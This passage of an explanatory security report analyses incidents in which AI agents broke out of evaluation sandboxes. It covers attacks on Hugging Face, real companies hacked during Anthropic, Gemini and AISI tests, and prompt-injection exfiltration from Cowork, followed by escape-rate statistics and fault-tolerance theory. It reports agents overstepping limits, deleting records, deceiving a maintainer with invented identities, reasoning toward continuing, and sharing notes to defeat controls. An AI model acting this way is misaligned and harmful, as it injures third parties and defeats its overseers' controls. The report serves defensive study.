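The agents' largest single gain in access at Hugging Face came through a shared service for connecting to clusters, whose account had full administrator rights by mistake. When an agent read that service's credential on the evening of July 11, it gained access to several clusters at once. If the account's rights had been correctly limited, the agents would have had only a node and whatever they could reach from it.

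A compromised worker could also read other credentials, including the key to the private network and the signing key for identity tokens. With the signing key, the agents could issue themselves valid identities without stealing any more. Noze concludes that weaknesses in identity management contributed more to the intrusion than flaws in code, and the sequence of events supports this. The agents got in through zero-days, but ordinary mistakes in permissions determined how much they could reach once inside.

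OpenAI's shared credential did similar harm. The runs were in separate containers, but the package service treated them all as the same user, so when one agent gave the credential administrator rights, every run gained them.

Material stolen by earlier agents also remained available to later ones. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased model found a signing key, and code for forging administrator identities with it, in a part of the package service that anyone could read. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) blames the clean-up after the first compromise for leaving this material there. By OpenAI's dates, however, agents stole the key on July 13, a week after the rebuild, so the July 5 clean-up probably could not have removed it. No clean-up followed the second compromise because nobody had noticed it.

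Several limits did hold. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker and obtained that node's temporary credentials. The credentials let it read information about its own node, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. These refusals are the incident's best evidence for least privilege, because the agent tried to get more access and failed. Modal's platform also kept the agents inside the one customer's container they had taken over.

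Hugging Face found no changes to its customers' models and datasets, and the software it publishes matched the expected digital fingerprints. Agents read an internal database but wrote nothing to it, and network records rule out a bulk copy. These findings are good news for users but weaker evidence that the company's barriers worked, because agents had permission to change source code. They proposed one change to a private repository, apparently to see what the automatic build system would do, and nobody merged it. An intruder who wanted to poison published software would have used that access differently. The same caution applies to OpenAI. Agents replaced a trusted test image in the package service's store with their own, and OpenAI found no sign that any run had loaded the replacement.

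### Speed, or a principle that nobody had applied

OpenAI describes the incident as a critical shift. It advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are limited by human attention, and to expect attackers who discover flaws faster, pursue many routes at once and attack security controls. If that is the main lesson, assuming compromise may have been sound advice, and the agents may simply have moved too fast for defenders who followed it.

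Horatau, a security engineer, thinks the model's capabilities have distracted people from an ordinary design failure. Browser makers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually take over a browser's sandbox, and they limit what the attacker can do next. He argues that OpenAI put a model trained to find and exploit flaws next to a shared service with internet access and did not plan for the sandbox to fail.

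Horatau is right about the package service but too sweeping about OpenAI. On July 9 an agent had complete control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and separate network controls still blocked it from getting out. Someone had planned for the virtual machine to be compromised, but not for the same to happen to the package service on the other side of the boundary, which every agent could attack and which could reach places the agents could not.

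One way to decide between the explanations is to ask whether a slower attacker would have failed at each step. A slower attacker would still have found the package service connected to the internet and the over-privileged account at Hugging Face, and the two weeks after June 27 would have been enough time for almost any attacker. But a slower intruder at Hugging Face might have been caught on Monday morning with access to little more than one node, and the five and a half hours on July 19 might have been quick enough. Speed increased the damage at both companies, but missing limits made most of it possible.

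The agents' skill at finding flaws is harder to discount. They found a series of unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product within about seven weeks, and even a careful design would have included flawed software. OpenAI's answer is to require several independent controls for each purpose. If an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent controls, it has a 0.1% chance of getting past all of them. If all three rely on one package service, a single flaw in that service may defeat them all, and the chance is again near 10%. OpenAI's July arrangement was closer to the second case than its number of layers suggested.

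OpenAI's new design assumes that an attacker may control any individual run, service or machine. OpenAI no longer lets high-risk runs reach the internet, even indirectly. Two separate layers restrict their network access, and OpenAI wants few or no ways out even from a cluster that an attacker has taken over completely. It also plans to have its own AI agents attack these limits continually, because settings drift and an attacker may now find a small mistake within hours. OpenAI's report describes the design but does not yet include results from attacking it. Saltzer and Schroeder would have recognised the rule of designing for compromise, which OpenAI adopted more fully because of what the agents did. OpenAI still calls least privilege and segmentation as vital as ever.

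## Whether a sandbox can be trusted to hold an AI agent

All the agents that attacked Hugging Face started out in sandboxes. If a regulator had asked OpenAI about its cybersecurity tests that week, "they run in a sandbox" would have been a truthful but nearly useless answer, because it leaves out which systems the sandbox protects and why anyone expects it to contain the agents.

### Five grounds for trusting a sandbox

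Suppose the firm with 200 staff hires a contractor whose AI agent will look for flaws in a copy of the firm's website. The contractor promises that the agent runs in a sandbox and can't touch the live site. If a manager asks how he knows, he could give any of five answers, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. He told the model that it has no internet access.
2. He and the supplier of the test environment both believe that it has none.
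3. Software within the agent's reach, such as a proxy, blocks outside connections.
4. A more privileged layer that the agent doesn't control blocks them, such as the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines.
5. No connection exists, because nobody has attached the machines to an outside network.

The first answer depends on the model's cooperation, and the second depends on two companies having understood each other. In the third, the agent can attack its own confinement, so it is a poor choice for an agent used to find flaws in software. The fourth also depends on software, but the agent has less contact with that software, and engineers have usually tested it for longer. The fifth leaves the agent no network software to attack.

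A boundary that rests only on the first three grounds is a soft sandbox. A hard boundary is enforced by something outside the agent's control and has been independently checked. Without that check, anyone relying on a hypervisor rule is partly assuming that it works.

The difference between soft and hard is one of degree. OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, a layer that should have been beyond their reach. The fifth ground is also rarely available in full. AI companies run their best models on their own servers, so an agent that uses one needs at least a connection to the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to permit only that connection by default, and to keep its access keys outside the sandbox.

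Researchers who run a small model on their own hardware don't need even that. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, where they tested an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, on an isolated network of 33 machines. They relied on the fourth ground, with network limits that the hypervisor enforced. They also used launch attestation, which checks that a machine has started up in its approved state.

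None of the five grounds covers what an agent can learn from inside the sandbox. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's evaluations

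OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had built the environments. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. The boundary therefore rested on the first two grounds, the statement and the belief, and both were false.

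The review had also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. That brought the total to seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
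| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target; took credentials and user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
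| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | At first took the internet for a replica, then realised its target was real and stopped |

The models exploited weaknesses that took no advanced hacking, such as poor passwords and services that required no login. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular was watching the runs closely enough to stop them. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, said the apparent lack of real-time monitoring concerned him (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). The runs were long enough that even a fairly slow monitor might have prevented some of the damage.

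### How the models weighed the evidence

In July, Anthropic said the attacks happened mainly because the models were wrongly told in the prompt that there was no internet, so they assumed whatever they found was part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation and said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same outputs, one at a time, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the task, and these were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's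 reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

The internal research model may have stopped by chance rather than out of good behaviour, since it carried on attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked much less often when the researchers added them.

What a tester tells the model matters, and so does the wording. Anthropic now asks its partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions of the environment. If somebody leaves the internet on by mistake, an instruction still applies, but a description becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation.

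In a simulated replication of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so in about 30%. That is a real improvement, but it hardly changes what the sandbox must withstand, because at 30% a run, the chance of seeing this behavior at least once in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The models said each time that they thought they were in a simulation, which they were, so the rates in real systems could be quite different.

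### Gemini and three organisations

Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini reached three real organisations in May 2026. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares this incident with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, relying on what Google and Irregular told Reuters and The Guardian. A supposedly closed environment again had an unintended route to the internet, and one fictional target again shared a name with a real company. Gemini guessed a password to reach that company, and reached the other two organisations with credentials it had found in public code repositories.

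Google said that Gemini had mistaken the sites for targets within the scope of its test, and that it stopped in all three cases. This is better than what Opus 4.7 did, but Gemini stopped only after it had got in. Raftari concludes that stopping can't replace a check, before the agent logs in, on whether it may use a credential.

Google at first disclosed nothing because it judged that the companies weren't damaged, and it has published no technical report. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long Gemini was inside the companies' systems, what it read, or whether the fault was the same one that affected Anthropic. Both developers were relying on the same supplier, which believed its environments were closed.

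### A model with permission to use the internet

AISI's testers deliberately gave agents open internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, as was standard in its cyber tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

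Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes to nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

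AISI stresses that no agent escaped. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out. The sandbox protected AISI, but nothing comparable protected the maintainer, and AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

General security monitoring eventually flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff ended every run within an hour. In Schwartau's terms, the response time was short, but the detection time was up to three days. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It no longer grants that access by default.

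A mistake in some prompts led agents to think the challenge had no permitted solution. This probably contributed, but agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports later simulations in which Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Results were similar but less marked for other companies' models. This is strong evidence against the first ground, because the model could state that real people would be harmed and attacked anyway. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

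### Misconfiguration, permission and escape

Early press coverage blurred these cases together. Nolan wrote that Claude "broke out" of an isolated environment, as OpenAI's models had. Anthropic objects that its models left by an open path, whereas OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw. Anthropic is right about the mechanism, and the two cases need different remedies. An engineer can find an open path by testing the connection before a run, but an unknown flaw may go undetected in every such test, so it calls for another barrier behind it. Neither remedy would have helped at AISI, where the path was open on purpose but the agents could do too much with it.

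For the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted, the difference is academic.

When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found no case in which a model had broken its sandbox to reach something outside. It did find models using various misconfigurations, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. These findings offer only limited reassurance, because an escape shows that an agent can defeat a control, while the use of a misconfiguration shows what the agent does when no control is in the way and leaves open whether it could have defeated one.

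Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around limits in its own web-fetching tool and accessing data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic found minimal harm. Few people would call this a sandbox escape, but the limits Claude worked around were software within its reach.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an engineer runs an agent in a sandbox 300 times and it never gets out. Call the chance of an escape in any one run p. If the runs are independent, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

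(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent never escapes the sandbox in n test runs, the 95% upper bound on its escape rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without an escape, the bound is 1%, and at that rate a company that then launched 10,000 runs would expect 100 escapes. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million runs without an escape.

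The other five models AISI tested did nothing out of bounds in a combined 44 runs. Even if all five had the same rate of misbehaviour, that record would be compatible with a rate of about 7%.

Averaging over a large number of runs can make an agent look safer than it is. Six runs in Anthropic's 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one in five of its runs at AISI, almost 5,000 times as often. The models and tasks differed, but much of the gap is probably because AISI gave every agent internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs may never have offered a usable way out. An engineer can't use an average over many environments to predict how the agent will behave in one with an open path.

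The bound also assumes that the engineer would notice every escape. If her checks catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 2%. Raftari, discussing the incident that Anthropic missed at first, likewise says that an audit's credibility depends on how much it covers.

Anthropic responded by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic's staff already knew what these four looked like. A model used as a reviewer can also miss incidents. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads models' reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted that model's argument that everything was simulated.

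AI agents can also break the assumption that the runs are independent. Suppose a sandbox has one hole among 1,000 places to look, and each agent checks one place. If the agents choose at random and share nothing, each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the hole, and 1,000 of them together have about a 63% chance. If each agent instead leaves a note of where it looked, later agents can skip those places, so every clean run raises the next agent's chance. That chance is one in 700 after 300 clean runs and one in 100 after 900, and the hole is certain to be found by the thousandth run.

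OpenAI's agents shared notes like this through the package service. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Sharing also makes runs fail together. Suppose the engineer's 300 agents work in three groups of 100, and one agent's discovery would free its whole group. She then has closer to three trials than 300. With n = 3, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63%. Running agents in the same environment has the same effect, as when four runs of Opus 4.7 all attacked the same company.

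The agent also changes with each new model. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, were less harmful than Mythos 5 in AISI's replications. Testers can't assume that a new release will be safer or worse, so they have to restart the count of clean runs each time.

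An attacker can get past a good defence by trying repeatedly, even without learning from failed attempts. On a test of prompt injection, a single attack on Opus 4.7 succeeds about 0.1% of the time. With 100 attempts that adapt to earlier failures, the chance of succeeding at least once is 5 to 6%. Repetition alone is enough to explain this increase, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, of the time.

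### How Anthropic contains its deployed agents

For the agents it sells, Anthropic tries to limit what Claude can access before trying to influence what Claude does. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three designs, which differ mainly in how much the user can be expected to supervise.

When someone asks Claude to run code on the claude.ai website, the code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. Claude Code, the programming agent, has to work on the user's machine, and at first it asked for permission before most risky actions. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. It prevents changes outside the project's folder and blocks network access by default. Requests for permission fell by 84%.

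Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a command before approving it. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has chosen, and the user's stored credentials stay outside. Six mechanisms isolate the virtual machine. Two work from outside its operating system, so they would still work even if an agent gained full control inside. Anthropic kept the other four simple because those two provide most of the isolation.

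As a general rule, code that an agent controls must not enforce the agent's own limits, because an agent that takes over the machine could then remove them. For the same reason, the firm keeps its backups where the administrator's account can't reach them.

An exercise in February 2026 showed why Anthropic doesn't rely on the model alone. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a set of routine-looking instructions, one of which told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeats. The defences that look for suspicious instructions didn't catch the request because it came from the user. Blocking outside connections would have stopped the attack, as would keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them.

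Cowork had such a block, but it failed. Its proxy allowed traffic only to approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that same service. The proxy let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic said that the sandbox had worked perfectly and the data was still exfiltrated.

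OpenAI's package service had failed for a similar reason. In both cases, engineers approved a destination for one purpose, but it allowed more than they intended. Anthropic now treats approving an address as allowing everything an agent can do there.

The company fixed this by adding a second proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. This proxy sits inside the virtual machine because only software there can tell where a request came from. It is therefore closer to the agent than the general rule recommends, and an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with it.

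Anthropic noticed that the standard components, such as the hypervisor, had held, while the proxy it wrote itself had not. Attackers have had many years to work on the standard components. But strong isolation can also hinder defenders. Cowork's virtual machine keeps out a company's endpoint detection software, so a structural control weakens a reactive one. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but that isn't the same as watching live.

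### Checking and measuring a sandbox

These products are built for an agent that is mostly trying to help. Tests of hacking ability need stronger containment, but Anthropic conceded in August that its tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that the challenge has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. A monitor should also follow each run and end it if the agent goes out of bounds.

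The most direct way to check a sandbox is to have the model try to escape before the real tests begin. The model is closely supervised, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. This lets the tester use the agent's skill to find weaknesses. The 3/n rule still applies to the result, which holds only for the model that made the attempt.

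AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for the same ability, in March 2026. It tests whether agents can break out of containers, the weaker kind of isolation. A benchmark like this can show that a sandbox is inadequate for a given model, but not that it is adequate, since the agent may find a way out that the benchmark didn't include.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a way to judge the evidence as a whole. They describe a sandbox as

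S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

For the contractor at the firm, U is his agent, E is the copy of the website, and B is the boundary around them. C is the range of conditions he can vary, M is the monitoring, I is the means of intervening, A is the saved records, and R is the remaining risk. Writing these down forces him to be more specific than if he said "it runs in a sandbox", which means only that some B exists.

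Singh and colleagues then separate what the tester observed from what he wants to conclude. The contractor may have observed that the agent stayed inside during 50 runs against the copy, and he wants to conclude that the live site is safe. That conclusion depends on assumptions, such as that the tests covered the relevant conditions and that his monitoring would have detected an escape. The framework requires him to state these assumptions so that others can challenge them.

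It has fifteen dimensions of evidence, and a claim can score no higher than the weakest dimension it needs. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 3, that the contractor scores 3 for his virtual machine, 3 for his records and 0 for checking the network settings. The average is 2, but under the rule of Singh and colleagues, his claim that the agent can't reach the live site scores 0. That is the right score for environments like Irregular's, where better isolation of the machines would have made no difference while the internet was open.

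The framework leaves much to judgement, especially which dimensions a claim needs. A contractor who forgets that the network matters will also leave it out of the score. The framework's four worked examples, which include driving and industrial control, illustrate how to apply the rule but don't establish that sandboxes with better scores fail less often.

Raftari's proposal is closer to daily operations. He wants testers to verify the boundary before and during the agent's run, and to write each test's scope in a form that software can enforce. He also wants monitoring to follow activity across runs, which would have helped against agents that left notes for each other. He offers seven hypotheses for others to test, so for now the proposal is more a reasonable research programme than a proven method.

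### Precise permissions or stronger isolation

A sceptic could say that most of this attention to isolation is misplaced. Anthropic's models and Gemini used connections that someone had left open, and AISI's agents used one that the testers had provided. Files left Cowork through an approved address. Even OpenAI's agents, which took over virtual machines, reached the internet through a service they had permission to use. On this view, engineers should spend their next hour specifying exactly what an agent may do, because strengthening the isolation around it would be wasted effort.

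Raftari points out that a network connection carries an attack on a real company in the same way as an attack on a practice target, so being able to reach a system must not count as permission to attack it. A precise policy could separate the two. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, so a rule that allowed downloads from chosen sources and blocked posting anywhere would have met that need and kept the agents away from the maintainer.

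The incidents largely support this, but they are a biased sample. Agents take the easiest way out, so they have little reason to attack the sandbox's isolation while other paths are open. Engineers have also spent decades strengthening hypervisors, which is partly why the failures occur elsewhere. If testers close the open paths, more agents will presumably try what OpenAI's agents tried on July 9.

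Precise policies are also hard to write, and Christodorescu and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved for agents that may have read untrusted text. Every exception needs software to enforce it, and that software is often new and custom-written, like the proxy that failed in Cowork. A policy also needs isolation, because an agent that can take over the software enforcing the policy can ignore it, however carefully it is worded.

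The sceptic is probably right that an ordinary company running agents on office work should fix permissions before strengthening the sandbox, because standard virtual machines are good and permissions are usually badly set up. Someone testing a model trained to find flaws has to do both, because once the permissions are tight, the model may attack the software that enforces them. Where the task allows it, the tester's best option is to remove the network connection, which is the simplest policy to write and the strongest isolation available.

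## What can still be trusted when any part may be compromised

If an agent can attack the software that confines it, a critic can argue that the principle undermines itself. The firm with 200 staff assumes that an attacker may take over its web server, so it puts a firewall in front of the database. But the attacker may take over the firewall too, so the firm adds monitoring, and then something to watch the monitoring. An attacker might control each new safeguard as well, so the firm never reaches one it can rely on. No design can satisfy the principle unless some part is exempt from suspicion, and that exemption seems to contradict the principle.

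No design survives the compromise of everything, as the critic says, but "any part may be compromised" doesn't mean that all parts may be compromised at once. Any of the firm's 200 employees may be off sick tomorrow, so the firm makes sure that no essential job depends on one person. It can be well prepared without a plan for a day when all 200 are off.

To use the principle, engineers have to name the parts that must not fail and say how many of the others may fail at the same time.

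### The trusted base

A system's trusted base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. They are called "trusted" because security depends on them, whether or not they are reliable. For example, a badly configured firewall belongs to the trusted base if a database is safe only while that firewall works.

Which parts belong to the base depends on what the firm wants to protect. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* argues that there can't be an absolute notion of a secure system because users' needs differ, just as an act may be legal in Britain and illegal in the US because their laws differ. A user can only ask whether a system will meet a stated policy.

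One of the firm's policies is that the website's account can't export the customer table. The trusted base for this policy includes the database software, the operating system under it and the administrators' accounts. It doesn't include the website, because the policy is supposed to hold even after an attacker takes the website over. Another policy is that the firm can restore its data after an attack, which depends on the backup disk, the locked drawer and whoever has the key. An attacker who takes over the database server defeats the first policy but not the second.

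*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, sets out the requirements for a trusted base. It must check every request that crosses the boundary, be tamper-proof, and be correct, which is easier to establish if it is small. OpenAI's shared package service was part of the trusted base for keeping agents off the internet.

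Engineers chose to end the chain of trust at this base, and they may have chosen badly. Naming the base doesn't make it trustworthy, but it gives them a short list of things to examine closely, and they know what they would lose if one failed.

### Agreement among traitors

A system can also be built so that it doesn't depend on any one machine, provided not too many fail at once. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many failures such a system can tolerate.

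"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who may say anything, including different things to different people. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Three generals can't reliably coordinate if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that his own order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which because he receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, since the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 reasons the same way and retreats, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

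A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues derive this from the three-general case, in which even one traitor is too many. If six generals could cope with two traitors, then three generals could cope with one, by each playing the parts of two of the six. The single traitor would play at most two traitors, which the six could handle. Since three generals cannot cope with one traitor, six cannot cope with two.

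This protection takes many messages. With their method, one order among four generals takes nine messages, and one among seven generals, up to two of them traitors, takes 156. Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order. But the signing keys then become part of the trusted base, and at Hugging Face the agents stole a signing key.

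Computers can take the generals' place, with several copies of a service voting on each result, and the slowdown can be tolerable. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) describes a file system with four or seven copies that ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file systems with only one copy.

The method protects the accuracy of data but not its secrecy, because one compromised copy can leak everything it holds. Suppose the firm keeps four copies of its customer database, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of taking over each. To break the guarantee of correct records, the attacker must take over at least two copies, and the chance of that is about 1.4%, compared with 5% for a single database. But one copy is enough to steal the records, and the chance of taking over at least one rises to about 19%.

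A patient attacker could also take over the copies one at a time until too many were compromised. Castro and Liskov therefore restarted each copy regularly from verified software, whether or not anyone suspected an intrusion. The system then works correctly as long as fewer than a third of the copies fail within a short window, perhaps a few minutes, rather than over its whole life. In Schwartau's terms, the defense no longer depends on detection time, because nobody has to notice the intruder.

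It also requires each machine to have a trusted base: a secure chip to hold its key, memory that a remote attacker can't alter, and a timer that the attacker can't slow down. A restart removes the intruder but not the flaw, so the attacker can break in again the same way.

### Why copies fail together

The 1.4% figure assumes that the four databases fail independently. Castro and Liskov explain in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999) that, for this to hold under attack, each copy should run different code on a different operating system, with its own administrator and master password. If the firm instead installs the same database software four times, an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy can use it against all four. The chance of losing two or more then goes back up to 5%, and the extra copies give no protection against that attacker.

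Writing each version separately protects against shared faults less well than expected, as Knight and Leveson found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without consulting each other. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests. In a further million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

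About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student tested whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The students didn't copy this mistake from each other, but it is an easy one to make.

AI models make separate versions of a program easy to produce, but they also make similar mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

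*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among three or five versions of a program on 224 programming problems. Voting achieved only 43 or 44% of the improvement it would give if the versions failed independently, and under 30% when one model had written all the versions. A firm that wants different versions of its software should therefore at least use different models to write them.

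Both experiments probably overstate how well voting defends against attack, because they tested the programs on inputs that nobody had chosen to defeat the vote. An attacker needs only one input that makes most of the versions fail, and can search for it. Such an input may exist even for a group of programs that passed a million random tests.

### Two controls that each fail 5% of the time

The same reasoning applies to different kinds of controls, such as the firm's firewall and its database permissions. Suppose each fails to stop 5% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both controls fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks. If the failures share a cause, such as a stolen administrator password that gives control of both, both may fail in up to 5% of attacks.

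Even a small shared cause makes a large difference. Let q be the chance that the attacker steals the password, and r the chance that each control fails for its own reasons when the password is safe. Both controls then fail with probability

q + (1 − q)r².

A firm might have two security controls that each fail 5% of the time, with one administrator whose password opens both. If the password has a 1% chance of being stolen, each control must have about a 4% chance of failing independently when it isn't, and the chance that both fail is about 1.2%. That is nearly five times the 0.25% expected if all failures were independent. Adding a third control that the same password opens only lowers the chance of all of them failing to about 1.0%. The firm would gain more by giving each control a different administrator.

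CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* shows how easily a good design can hide a shared cause of failure. The company confines its AI agents with seven layers of control, which it calls independent. One layer consists of containers, and another limits which files and addresses each process can reach. Both rely on an operating system's kernel, its core, so a single kernel flaw might defeat both. CrowdStrike acknowledges that the file and address limits can't withstand a kernel flaw and relies on the containers and the virtual machine as backup, but only the virtual machine is clearly separate. The design is still much better than a single barrier, though it has less depth than seven independent layers would.

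CrowdStrike also reports that none of its agents has escaped, but it doesn't give the number of runs, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the escape rate.

Testing two controls separately can't show that they fail independently. A tester has to attack both together, and by the 3/n rule it takes about 1,200 attacks without a joint failure to show that the joint rate is below 0.25%. If each control failed only once in 1,000 attacks, independence would imply a joint rate of one in a million, and showing that the rate is that low would take three million attacks without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where software must almost never fail.

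An attacker who can find new flaws changes these figures, most simply by making each control fail more often. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 20%, two independent controls fail together in 4% of attacks, 16 times as many as before. The second control now stops four of every five attacks that get past the first, down from 19 of every 20. It is still worth having, but the firm needs more independent controls to get the same protection.

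An attacker's ability to keep its progress matters even more. Suppose the firewall and the permissions each let through 5% of attempts. An attacker that has to beat both in a single attempt needs 400 attempts on average. If it can get past the firewall and stay there while it works on the permissions, it needs an average of 20 attempts for each, or 40 in all. OpenAI's agents kept their progress in this way by leaving notes for each other.

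Defenders can regain some of this protection by undoing the attacker's progress. If the firm rebuilt the machine behind the firewall after every five attempts on the permissions, the average number of attempts needed to get through both would rise from 40 to about 108. This assumes that the attacker has to break through the firewall afresh each time. An attacker who had found a reliable flaw in the firewall would get back in immediately.

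Finally, attackers deliberately look for shared causes of failure, such as a password or management tool that controls several defences, because these save them the most work. They can also attack the defences directly. A monitoring program with administrator rights on every computer in a firm may catch intruders, but a flaw in it could let an attacker control all of those computers. Before adding a control, engineers should therefore ask what an attacker would gain by taking it over.

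### Treating an AI agent as a compromised insider

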